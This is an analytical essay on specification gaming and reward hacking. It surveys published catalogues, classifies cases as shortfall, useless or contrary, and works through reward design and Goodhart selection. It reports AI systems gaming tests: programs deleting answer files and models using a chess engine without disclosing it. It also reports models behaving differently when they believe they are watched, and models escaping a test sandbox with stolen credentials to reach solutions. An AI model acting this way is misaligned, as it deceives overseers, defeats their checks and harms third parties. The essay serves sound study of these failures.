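The older collection, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), covers experiments in which programs or simulated creatures reproduce with random changes. A "fitness function", which serves as the proxy, determines which of them breed. Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked the field's mailing lists for anecdotes, received 90 submissions and published 32 as what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The stories are first-hand, because everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author. Two of the collection's four groups concern gaming: badly specified fitness functions, and bugs that evolution exploited. The other two cover solutions that exceeded expectations and solutions that resembled natural ones, so not all 32 anecdotes are failures.

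Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published a broader list in April 2018, merging several existing collections and inviting new entries through an online form. It grew from 30 examples to 50, and the 2020 DeepMind post by Krakovna and colleagues put it at around 60. A copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, stored in April 2024, has 62 entries, 14 of them from the digital-evolution collection, and its newest source dates from 2021. The list evidently stopped growing around the time of the 2020 post. Researchers went on reporting new cases, so this was probably because its keepers gave it less attention.

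The list includes behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Krakovna checked submissions against this definition and left out results that were only surprising or only suboptimal. The definition doesn't distinguish useless results from those contrary to the goal. It also covers some entries where it is hard to say anything went wrong. In one, researchers had disabled a robot arm's gripper, and the arm learned to hit a box in a way that forced the gripper open so that it could pick the box up. In another, an agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* made a key reappear through an apparent flaw in the software, which may be an intended feature of the game, according to a note on the entry.

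Krakovna and colleagues say they have no objective way to tell gaming a reward from brilliant play. They place both on one spectrum, with a flipped toy block at one end and a famous winning move by the Go program AlphaGo at the other. They also say that exploiting a loophole is a good sign to someone testing a learning algorithm, because the algorithm has found a new way to achieve what its reward specified.

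*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a sequel to the 2018 collection, and Lehman, Clune and Krakovna are among its authors. It contains 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented by the scientists involved. It mostly covers surprises that turned up during other work, rather than tests staged to see whether a model would misbehave. Like its predecessor, it includes triumphs, such as the AlphaGo move.

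### Sorting eight cases

The most famous entry in these lists comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

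Later accounts of the *CoastRunners* example change some details. Krakovna and colleagues write that the agent received a "shaping reward" for hitting the targets. A shaping reward is extra reward that a designer adds to encourage progress, but OpenAI added nothing to the game's own score. Dharna and colleagues, who set out to verify their anecdotes, call *CoastRunners* an Atari game, but OpenAI ran it as a web game.

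The boat did no better at the goal of finishing than one drifting at the starting line. Its 20 per cent lead was on the proxy and doesn't measure how badly it raced. OpenAI does not report whether the boat ever finished earlier in training, so we can't tell whether it had become worse at finishing.

The simulated hand that hovered in front of a ball achieved no more than a motionless hand would have, but it also fooled its human judges into thinking it had grasped the ball. If they had gone on to rely on the robot, that false belief could have left them worse off than having no robot. OpenAI dealt with this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

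In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could move across land, using their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds as the measure of fitness. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to travel a bit further. Sims then changed the simulation so that creatures settled before the measurement began. Falling over was contrary to the goal because a creature that can move only once cannot walk, though some might call it a shortfall because the creature did cover some ground.

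An evolutionary algorithm produced a camera lens system that outperformed the best known designs by a factor of two. One of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick, so the design was useless, but it did no damage because the older designs were still available.

The programmer of an agent playing *Pokémon Red* tried to encourage exploration by rewarding the agent whenever the screen looked unlike any it had seen before. The agent soon left the first room and went outdoors, but then it stayed in one part of the starting town, where rippling water and animated flowers kept producing new images. Dharna and colleagues report that the programmer fixed this by raising the threshold for what counted as new.

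The program GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it and keeping those that pass more tests. In one case, the tests for a sorting program checked whether its output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared a program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One evolved version deleted the files, and then it and all the other versions received perfect scores.

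In the last case, a programming error flipped the sign of the reward that developers were using to make a language model's writing more positive. The same error flipped the sign of the KL penalty. As a result, the model produced fluent but extremely negative text, much of it obscene.

| Case | What doing nothing would mean | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Pokémon* agent watches flowers | Staying in the first room | Shortfall |
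| Boat circles in a lagoon | Drifting at the start | Useless |
| Hand hovers in front of a ball | Keeping the hand still | Useless |
| Creatures fall over | Standing still | Useless |
| Lens 20 metres thick | Keeping the existing designs | Useless |
| Sorting program returns an empty list | Leaving the faulty program alone | Contrary |
| Evolved program deletes the answers | Leaving the faulty program alone | Contrary |
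| Language model with a flipped reward | Keeping the original model | Contrary |

Three of the eight outcomes are contrary to the goal, four are useless and one is a shortfall. Whether the sorting program counts as contrary depends on the baseline. Before the repair it sorted some lists correctly, so a user who installed the repaired version would be worse off. Compared with having no sorting program, the repaired version, which returns an empty list, is only useless. The flipped reward is contrary by any baseline, but it fails the correlation condition of Laidlaw and colleagues, since a reward for the opposite of the goal is not a proxy for it. Excluding it would leave only two contrary outcomes, both from software repair.

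Contrary outcomes are probably rarer in the lists as a whole than in these eight cases, which are not a random sample. Marklund and colleagues observe that most examples of reward hacking in earlier work are benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. For example, OpenAI called the boat "harmless and amusing", and several of the fixes above took one change to the scoring.

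How reassuring this is depends on whether the benign cases could have turned out worse. In most of them, doing nothing is already the worst possible result for the intended goal. A boat that never moves, for example, has completely failed to race. The contrary cases all began with something worth keeping, such as a partly working program, a set of files or a fluent model. Simulators and games mostly lack such things, so the lists would contain few contrary outcomes even if reward hacking regularly caused damage wherever damage was possible.

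A real robot may have produced an outcome contrary to its owner's goal. The owner of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, connected it to a neural network and rewarded it for speed, with a penalty whenever its bumper sensors touched something. It learned to drive backwards, because it has no bumpers at the back. If it hit furniture while reversing, it did worse at avoiding collisions than a Roomba that stayed parked. However, this account rests on one social media post, which doesn't describe what the robot hit.

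A case from July 2026 is much more serious. OpenAI reported that two of its models had broken out of an isolated environment during a test of their ability to exploit software vulnerabilities. They used stolen credentials and several security flaws to get into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face and reached the test's solutions. The developers had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test. Hugging Face would not have had a break-in if nobody had run the test, and the outcome is contrary to the goal by almost any other baseline too. The models could cause it because they had access, though unintended, to things other people valued.

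### Why the lists give no rate

These catalogues can't show how often optimising a proxy goes wrong. That would require counting all attempts, including ordinary successes, which people have little reason to report. Lehman and colleagues say that a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they did select is likely the most common kind of surprise in digital evolution, but surprises may be a small part of the work.

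Dull failures are missing too. If an agent with a poor reward performs slightly below expectations, there is no loophole to describe, and Krakovna's definition would exclude the case anyway. Yet bad proxies may usually produce failures of this kind. Even striking failures often go unrecorded, because researchers regard them as a nuisance. As Lehman and colleagues put it, "Bugs are fixed, experiments are refocused", and people share the story only in conversation. In one of their anecdotes, physicists asked for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and simulated evolution put all the atoms at the same point in space. After the physicists corrected their model, it found another arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they abandoned the collaboration.

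Somebody also has to notice the outcome for it to be counted, and the lists favour hacks that look absurd on video. Charles Ofria, who studies digital organisms, wanted to stop them from evolving to reproduce faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that had sped up. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop reproducing during the test. Ofria found out because he was tracking reproduction rates in the main population, which began to climb when they should have stayed level. Otherwise, the experiment would have seemed to work.

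The catalogues' selection of dramatic cases makes gaming look more extreme than it typically is, while poor reporting and undetected cases make it look rarer. The catalogues still show that gaming occurs with very different methods, from evolution to reinforcement learning, and with both hand-written and learned rewards. They also make it harder to dismiss each case as one designer's carelessness. Any single loophole looks obvious afterwards, but competent people found sixty of them, which suggests that designers can't foresee every loophole.

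### When the instruction is ambiguous

In the examples so far, such as the empty list, it has been fairly clear what the designers wanted. The classification is harder to apply when the instruction has more than one reasonable reading. This is often true for language models because they receive their tasks in ordinary prose.

In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which Astra, a leading OpenAI model, played chess against a strong program. According to the instructions, the test would evaluate "your ability to play chess" and only a win would score. Astra could access Stockfish, a chess engine, and used it in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. It never mentioned the engine in its final report.

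Hoang then asked what a model's own ability includes. OpenAI trains Astra to use tools, so the model might reasonably count the available tools as part of its ability. Hoang linked the phrase to a short definition that said the decisions must come from the model's own thinking. The definition did not mention engines or prohibit anything. Astra read it at the start of each of five games, did not use the engine and lost all five.

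The difference is too large to be chance. If the definition had no effect, the probability that the only five engine-free games out of 25 would be exactly the five that included it is 1 in 53,130. Five games are too few to establish the new rate, because a model that still used the engine 45 per cent of the time would go five games without it about once in 20 tries. Hoang later tried 41 wordings three times each, then ran ten new games with each of the five most promising, so that the final figures would not depend on lucky results in the first round. Three different definitions mentioning reasoning produced no engine use in 30 games in total. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" in the main instruction, with no definition, led to engine use in one game out of ten, and a definition that read "Your own knowledge" led to it in three out of ten.

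Hoang concludes that researchers should distinguish failing to infer an unstated rule from knowingly breaking a rule, and that the original result is weak evidence of the second. Hoang concedes that a test of chess ability reasonably implies that the model should choose its own moves.

In a comment on the post, Brendan Long argued that a system is dangerous precisely because it needs such careful wording. Hoang could try dozens of phrasings to see which one worked, but someone using a model for practical work has to know beforehand that it will do what they intend. This seems right, even if Astra's reading was entirely innocent.

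If a model cheats less after its instructions are reworded, that also may not mean it had honestly misunderstood the original ones. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts. When the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the figure fell to 7 per cent, although the line didn't specify which methods were allowed. Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57 to 53 per cent. So a new sentence can reduce cheating by making a model behave as if someone is watching, without resolving any ambiguity. Hoang's definition might have worked partly in this way, but the two experiments used different models and tasks, and peralice describes the findings as very tentative. Researchers could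 investigate this by showing Astra the original instructions in a separate conversation and asking whether they permit an engine. If it usually answered no and then used one anyway, ambiguity would be a poor explanation.

Researchers who build tests for reward hacking also have trouble deciding what counts. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants known loopholes in text-based games and leaves the instructions deliberately incomplete, because real instructions never list everything that is forbidden. It leaves open whether a model that triggers a planted loophole is acting deliberately or just exploring. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) compared two definitions in one setting where models could gain reward by flattering users. The broad definition counted any flattery at the expense of truth, while the narrow one required the model to sort users by how trusting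 they were and treat them differently. The share of cases in which the model's written reasoning revealed the hack was much lower under the narrow definition. Any percentage for reward hacking therefore needs to be reported with the definition used.

The objection that reward hacking is ill-defined is strongest against claims about what a model knew or intended. Whether an outcome is contrary, as defined here, depends on a goal and a baseline, not on knowledge or intent, so an innocent misreading and a deliberate deception are classified the same way. Astra's games can be classified once the goal and baseline are fixed. If the goal was to learn how well the model plays chess, nineteen wins by Stockfish provide no information about that, and anyone who credited them to Astra would be worse informed than if the games had never taken place. If the goal was to beat the opponent by any available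 means, the model did very well.

Ambiguity remains a problem when the designers have not decided what they want. The disabled gripper is an example, since the researchers would have been pleased with the same dexterity in another experiment. No definition of reward hacking can supply a missing goal, but experimenters can at least write the goal down before the run, in more detail than the instructions contain. The flattery study did this by giving each setting its own true reward. In one setting, that reward counted advising the user to talk to a human as good behaviour, although a judge told only to look for anything suspicious might have flagged it.

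## How hand-written rewards come to favour the wrong behaviour

A designer who knows exactly what they want can still write a reward that favours something else. Research on self-driving cars has plenty of examples, because people broadly agree on what good driving looks like and many teams have tried to score it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving programs, and applied a series of simple checks to their rewards. One was whether the reward agrees with people when everybody prefers one drive to another. On each of the first three checks, most or all of the rewards tested failed.

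### Four kinds of mistake

The simplest mistake is to leave something the designer cares about out of the reward. The quality of a drive depends on many things, including progress, collisions, fuel use, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' comfort and the effect on people outside the car. A reward that covers only progress and collisions gives the car no reason to avoid braking so hard that its passengers feel sick. The omission causes problems when the agent can earn more reward by sacrificing what was left out, as when a bonus for test results leads teachers to neglect other teaching.

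A reward can also include everything that matters but weigh it wrongly. Knox and colleagues suggest testing the weights by finding the level of risk at which a risky option and a safe one score equally. Suppose a car gets 1 point for arriving, loses 10 for crashing and gets 0 for staying in the garage. The expected score for driving is positive as long as the chance of a crash is below 1 in 11, so the reward favours driving at risks that no passenger would accept. To keep the car in the garage whenever the risk exceeds one in a million, the penalty would have to be about a million points. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a milder case, a football-playing robot that gets extra reward for reaching the ball. Over a match, the rewards for touching the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring. Adding a missing item to a reward therefore creates a new chance of error,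 because the item needs a weight.

Designers often reward something they can measure in place of what they care about, for example by giving points for dirt collected instead of dirt remaining. A current example is rewarding a language model for a correct final answer when the aim is sound reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of models working on difficult science problems, conjectures that models take shortcuts because, under this reward, guessing an answer and checking that it fits is always better than giving up. The study leaves the training experiment that would test this to future work.

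Finally, a rule can be right in every situation its author checked and wrong elsewhere. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) gives the example of a city that monitors traffic speeds only on highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. A designer may also make a faulty assumption without noticing. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system whose designer takes for granted that the routing software has no security holes.

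Checking a reward against ordinary behaviour does not rule out this last mistake. Laidlaw and co-authors' definition of reward hacking requires the proxy and the goal to be correlated under a base policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that this correlation does not limit how far the two can diverge in situations the base policy never visits. A reward might match people's judgement on every recorded human drive and still give a high score to something no human driver has ever tried.

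The categories overlap, since congestion on unmonitored streets is also an omission, but they are worth separating because they need different fixes. Adding sensors to the side streets would help the city, but more sensors would not fix a car's reward that penalises crashes too little.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses an idea from law and economics to argue that these mistakes are not ordinary carelessness. A complete contract would specify what each side owes in every possible circumstance, which no real contract does. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither party means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

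Hand-written rewards have gaps for much the same reasons that contracts do. Contracts are incomplete because people cannot think of every contingency, because drafting takes time and money, and because a court cannot enforce a term about something it cannot verify. Similarly, reward designers fail to foresee side effects, stop refining the reward when further work seems too expensive, and want some things that no known training method can produce. Some gaps are deliberate. The parties to a contract may expect to renegotiate once they know more, and a developer may release a system with a provisional reward and plan to revise it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

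Yet incomplete contracts mostly work, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why with a borrowed example in which a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. After the robot has learned a route, somebody puts a vase in the way. The reward includes no penalty for breaking the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker paid by the box would walk around it, knowing that the contract has implied terms that courts, employers and neighbours would enforce. The worker would probably also feel guilty about breaking it. A general rule against disturbing things would not give the robot the same judgement. If the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, the vase does not matter, unless it is a sacred object and the patients believe that breaking it will stop them from recovering. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need machines that can work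 out what a community would condemn.

Language models now have much of the knowledge that the box-carrying robot lacked, because they are trained on a vast amount of human writing. If asked, they can usually say that the vase matters. But a reward that counts only boxes does not reinforce acting on that knowledge.

One economic remedy for incomplete contracts is to make the agent the owner, as with the fast-food franchisees. The equivalent for a machine would be a reward based on broader results. The reward for a program that labels photographs on a social network, for example, might depend on the size of the network and bad publicity as well as the accuracy of the labels. That could discourage offensive labels that nobody thought to penalise. But revenue and publicity are proxies too, and one program's effect on them is hard to isolate.

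Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge an obvious weakness in the comparison with contracts. Unlike Kerr's employees, a machine gets its goal from its designer, so their goals should in principle match. They answer that a machine that maximises the written reward still conflicts with its designer once that reward differs from the designer's goal. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes their work as mostly a conceptual framework, which seems fair. It gives good reasons to expect gaps in any written reward, but no way to predict which gaps will matter or how much damage they will do. Designers also have an advantage over people who draft contracts. As *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) observes, the structure of the performance measure is unusually transparent in AI, so developers can study it before anyone relies on it.

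### Paying for progress

Many tasks give no reward until the end. An agent that begins by acting at random may never get there, and then it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add shaping rewards for steps along the way. Knox and colleagues found them in 13 of the 19 driving papers, for behaviour such as staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. These rules of thumb have exceptions. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

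In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) describe several such problems with a simulated robot arm that had 7.5 seconds to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when only a finished stack earned reward, so the researchers added smaller rewards of 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for stacking. They counted the brick as grasped if it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, reasoning that it could be that high only if the arm was holding it.

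In one version, Popov and colleagues measured from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over. Krakovna and colleagues say this point was the brick's underside, which is higher when the brick is upside down. They present its height as the reward for the stacking task, but Popov and colleagues describe the error as part of the grasping reward. A fuller description of a stack would also require the brick to be the right way up, with its underside lined up with the top of the other brick.

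In another version, the arm picked up the brick correctly but kept holding it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Measuring from a different point on the brick would not have helped, because this time the grasp was real. The reward favoured holding on to the brick, although grasping was meant only as a step towards stacking.

With better intermediate rewards, the arm did learn to stack, and trained arms eventually succeeded in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 attempts from random starting positions. Popov and colleagues also trained the arm without shaping. They rewarded only a completed stack, but started each practice attempt at a random point in a successful attempt, so the arm was often already close to finishing. Every training run then produced a reliable policy. But this method needs a demonstrator, or an agent that can already do at least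 part of the task.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning reward whenever it headed towards the goal.

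### Bonuses that cancel

The bicycle would have gained nothing from a lap if riding away had cost as much as riding towards the goal had earned. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its usual reward plus

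bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number of at most 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Ng and colleagues proved that a bonus of this form never changes which policy is best.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, include a small example with γ = 1. A bicycle starts at the first of four positions in a row, with the goal after the fourth. Each move loses 1 point, except the last, which earns 100. A naive designer adds 3 points for every move forward along the row. A careful designer gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and gives the goal 9 as well. Moving forward along the row still adds 3 points, but moving back now subtracts 3. In the table, a lap means going forward one position and back again.

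| Route | True reward | With the naive bonus | With the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One lap, then the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Fifty laps, then the goal | −3 | 156 | 6 |

A lap loses 2 points in moves. The naive bonus adds 3, for a net gain of 1, so another lap before finishing always increases the total. After fifty laps, the true reward is below the 0 that the designer would have got by not using the bicycle at all. With the potential-based bonus, the 3 points gained on the way forward are lost on the way back, so a lap still loses 2 points. Every total in the last column is 9 more than the true reward, so the routes keep their order.

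The same cancellation happens on any path. Starting in state s₀ and ending in s_T after T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

All the intermediate potentials cancel. If γ is below 1 and the task goes on indefinitely, the term for the final state shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀). This depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does, so every policy's score shifts by the same amount and near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

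The γ in the bonus is easy to overlook. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the designer uses the plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), as the bonus. Moving from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 3 adds 3 points, and moving back subtracts 3. But the loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 2.7, and the agent gains 0.3 from every round trip. With γ in the formula, the outward move adds only 2.7, so the round trip gains nothing.

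When γ is 1, the proof also assumes that every policy eventually reaches a single final state where rewards stop. The four-position example breaks this assumption because a rider could go back and forth forever, but under the potential-based bonus that rider would lose 2 points a lap. A time limit is more of a problem because, if practice can stop anywhere, the agent keeps the potential of the place where it stopped, and some policies gain more from this than others. The designer can avoid this by treating the potential as zero whenever practice stops.

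Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the main result to work by Porteus in 1975.

Many learning algorithms keep an estimate of how much reward each action will lead to. Wiewiora (2011) showed that an agent that receives a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as one that receives no bonus but starts with the potentials built into its estimates. The bonus is therefore a hint about which actions to try first. The ideal potential would equal each state's true long-run value, but a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task.

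*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful robotics projects have used ordinary shaping rewards, which lack this guarantee. In its tests on a simulated humanoid learning to run, potential-based bonuses barely sped up learning, though the results depended less on the size of the bonus than they did with ordinary shaping rewards.

The theorem doesn't help when the base reward is wrong. It preserves whichever policy was best before the bonus, so a robot rewarded for collecting dirt will still do best by tipping out its bin and collecting the same dirt again. In *CoastRunners*, OpenAI used the game's score as the whole reward, so adding potentials would leave the boat's circling as attractive as before. The theorem would help if finishing the race were the base reward and the targets were hints, because the hints would then have the wrong form and the theorem shows how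 to fix them. To apply it, a designer must first write down the true reward separately from the hints, which Knox and colleagues recommend anyway.

### When the means pay better than the end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that whether a small reward for an intermediate step is harmless depends on the environment. Its example has three states: a waiting state with a reward of 0, an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward M. In the waiting state, an agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. From the intermediate state, it can go straight to the goal or stay where it is. After the goal, it returns to the waiting state.

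Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps waiting, one step in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns 99 points every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average. An agent that never leaves the waiting state averages 0, and one that stays in the intermediate state averages −1, the worst possible.

Now suppose the designer encourages the policy by giving 1 point for the intermediate state instead of −1, a hundredth of the reward for the goal. Staying in the intermediate state now earns 1 point per step, while a full round earns 101 points in 102 steps, or 0.99 per step. The policy that maximises the written reward therefore goes to the intermediate state and stays there. Under the true reward, this is worse than never leaving the waiting state, so the outcome is contrary to the goal and not just a shortfall.

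In general, if the proxy pays r₁, r₂ and r₃ in the waiting state, the intermediate state and the goal, staying in the intermediate state is optimal when r₂ is greater than r₁ and

r₂ > (r₁ + εr₃) / (1 + ε)

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.99. When visits to the goal are rarer, a smaller reward is enough to trap the agent halfway.

Marklund and colleagues then consider proxies that mix a state's reward with its value, meaning how much better than average the agent can expect to do from there onwards:

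proxy = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

They prove that for any β above zero, however small, the agent will stay in the intermediate state if M is large enough and ε small enough. In the example above, a β of just over 0.02 is sufficient. The order of the claim matters, though. It starts with a small error and then finds an environment in which that error is ruinous, so it does not show that small errors are ruinous in most environments. The proof covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same thing to happen elsewhere under two conditions:

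1. Some states offer a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
2. Other states lead towards that reward and are easy to stay in or return to, but are themselves well below average.

Both conditions are plausible outside games. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A program rewarded for each short success could keep asking for one more minute indefinitely, whereas curing the patient would end its rewards. Its provider would presumably notice and fix this, but might then face the same problem with some other intermediate step.

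A state's value is also the ideal potential suggested by Ng and colleagues' theorem. Using this value as a reward can be safe or dangerous, depending on how the designer does it. If the agent receives the change in value when it moves, it gets nothing extra for staying put and loses whatever it gained if it goes back. If it receives the value itself at every step, it can keep collecting reward by staying in a promising state.

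### Would a learned reward avoid these mistakes?

Learning the reward from people's judgements should help with omissions such as the vase. Krakovna and colleagues note that further feedback can correct an agent once it starts to exploit an error.

Learning rewards from people's choices is less help in separating means from ends, because the choices mix the two. A person comparing two short clips of a game may prefer the one that ends with the player at the top of a ladder, because a key is then within reach, even if the player scores no points in either clip. The standard method assumes that the choice reflects only the rewards within the clips. Marklund and colleagues analyse the case where the clips show single moves from the same state and people also consider future prospects. With unlimited data, the method then learns the value of each state and treats it as the reward, which corresponds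 to β = 1. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, this traps the agent whenever the goal is worth more than about 1.01, barely more than the penalty for getting there. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value, and the problem remains.

In 2018 experiments with Atari games by Borja Ibarz and co-authors, an agent trained with a learned reward for *Montezuma's Revenge* climbed to the top rung of a ladder and stayed there.

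Language models can have the same problem as the bicycle. To teach mathematics, some developers use a process reward model, a neural network that scores each step of a solution. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found that adding up the scores taught models to write high-scoring preliminary thoughts and never solve the problem. They replaced the sum with the score of the worst step, so that extra steps could not raise the total. Training had collapsed almost at once with the sum, but with the minimum the models performed about as well as models trained by checking final answers, and needed 30 per cent as many training steps. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) had earlier reported nonsensical text and unnecessary steps from the same kind of reward, and also proposed limiting the total.

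Cheng and colleagues got their best model by combining the two kinds of reward, using a rule-based check of the final answer on only 10 per cent of the training problems. The hand-written check also had a loophole, because it accepted some long, highly repetitive answers as correct, and training on them could ruin a model within five updates.

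## Why stronger search selects the proxy's errors

An output can get a high proxy score because it is good or because the proxy overrates it. A search that keeps the highest scores favours both. The score has two parts:

proxy = goal + error

The error is positive when the proxy overrates an output and negative when it underrates one. Before selection, these errors may roughly cancel, but they don't among the highest-scoring outputs, because overrated outputs are more likely to score highly. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the same error on every output does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. If the error varies between outputs, the result depends on how large the errors can get and which outputs have the large ones.

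### Errors unrelated to quality

The simplest case has an error that is independent of the goal. Suppose both follow normal distributions with an average of 0, and the goal has variance a and the error variance b. If an output's proxy score is m and its goal score is g, its error must be m − g. The probability density of that combination is proportional to

exp( −g²/2a − (m − g)²/2b )

For a fixed m, this is largest where g/a = (m − g)/b. As a function of g it is another normal curve, which is symmetrical, so the most likely value is also the average:

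average goal, given a proxy score of m = m × a/(a + b)

If the goal and the error have equal variance, an output that scores 4 on the proxy has, on average, a goal value of 2 and an error of 2. The table applies this to best-of-n with both variances equal to 1.

| n | Proxy score of the chosen output | Its score on the goal | Best goal score among the n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
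| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

As the search gets stronger, the proxy score overstates the chosen output's quality by more, and that output falls further short of the best one available. But the chosen output also keeps getting better at meeting the goal, so it still makes sense to choose the one with the highest score.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the error to depend on the goal while keeping both normal. If their covariance is c, the multiplier a/(a + b) becomes

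(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The multiplier's numerator is the covariance between the goal and the proxy, and its sign determines whether selection helps or harms the goal, however strict the selection is. Gibbons's model of bonuses behaves the same way. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees a positive multiplier. If the goal and the proxy are jointly normal, stricter selection therefore cannot first raise the goal and then lower it.

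### The optimiser's curse

Decision analysts call the gap between the first two columns of scores the optimiser's curse, a term from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). An analyst who estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. The choice itself is not a mistake, since the options are equally good. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, because the highest estimate then depends more on true value and less on error. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected their figures for this effect, but the pattern remained.

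Smith and Winkler recommend "disciplined skepticism", which means adjusting the estimates by Bayesian methods. If true values and errors are normally distributed and the true values have a mean of 0, each estimate is multiplied by a/(a + b), where a is the variance of the true values and b is the variance of the error. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the analyst makes the same choice but expects less from it. If they are not, the choice can change. Suppose true values have a variance of 1. An estimate of 3 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while an estimate of 4 with an error variance of 4 shrinks to 0.8. Someone who compares the raw estimates picks the second option, whose high estimate is due more to measurement error.

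The adjustment requires knowing how much true values vary. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one published a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian models, which can estimate that variation from the whole set of options.

### Errors that are occasionally enormous

When two independent normal quantities add up to 10, they are much more likely to be about 5 each than 10 and 0. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Financial returns are a standard example. When an extreme score includes a heavy-tailed error, however, the error usually accounts for nearly all of the score.

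In a made-up example, half of a system's outputs are good, with a goal score of 1, and half are bad, with a goal score of −1. The chance that any output's error exceeds x is 1/x³, for any x of at least 1. To get a proxy score above a threshold t, a good output needs an error above t − 1, and a bad one needs an error above t + 1.

| Lowest proxy score accepted | Share of outputs accepted | Share of these that are good | Average goal |
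|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 52% | 96% | 0.93 |
| 3 | 7% | 89% | 0.78 |
| 11 | 0.08% | 63% | 0.27 |
| 101 | About 1 in a million | 51% | 0.03 |

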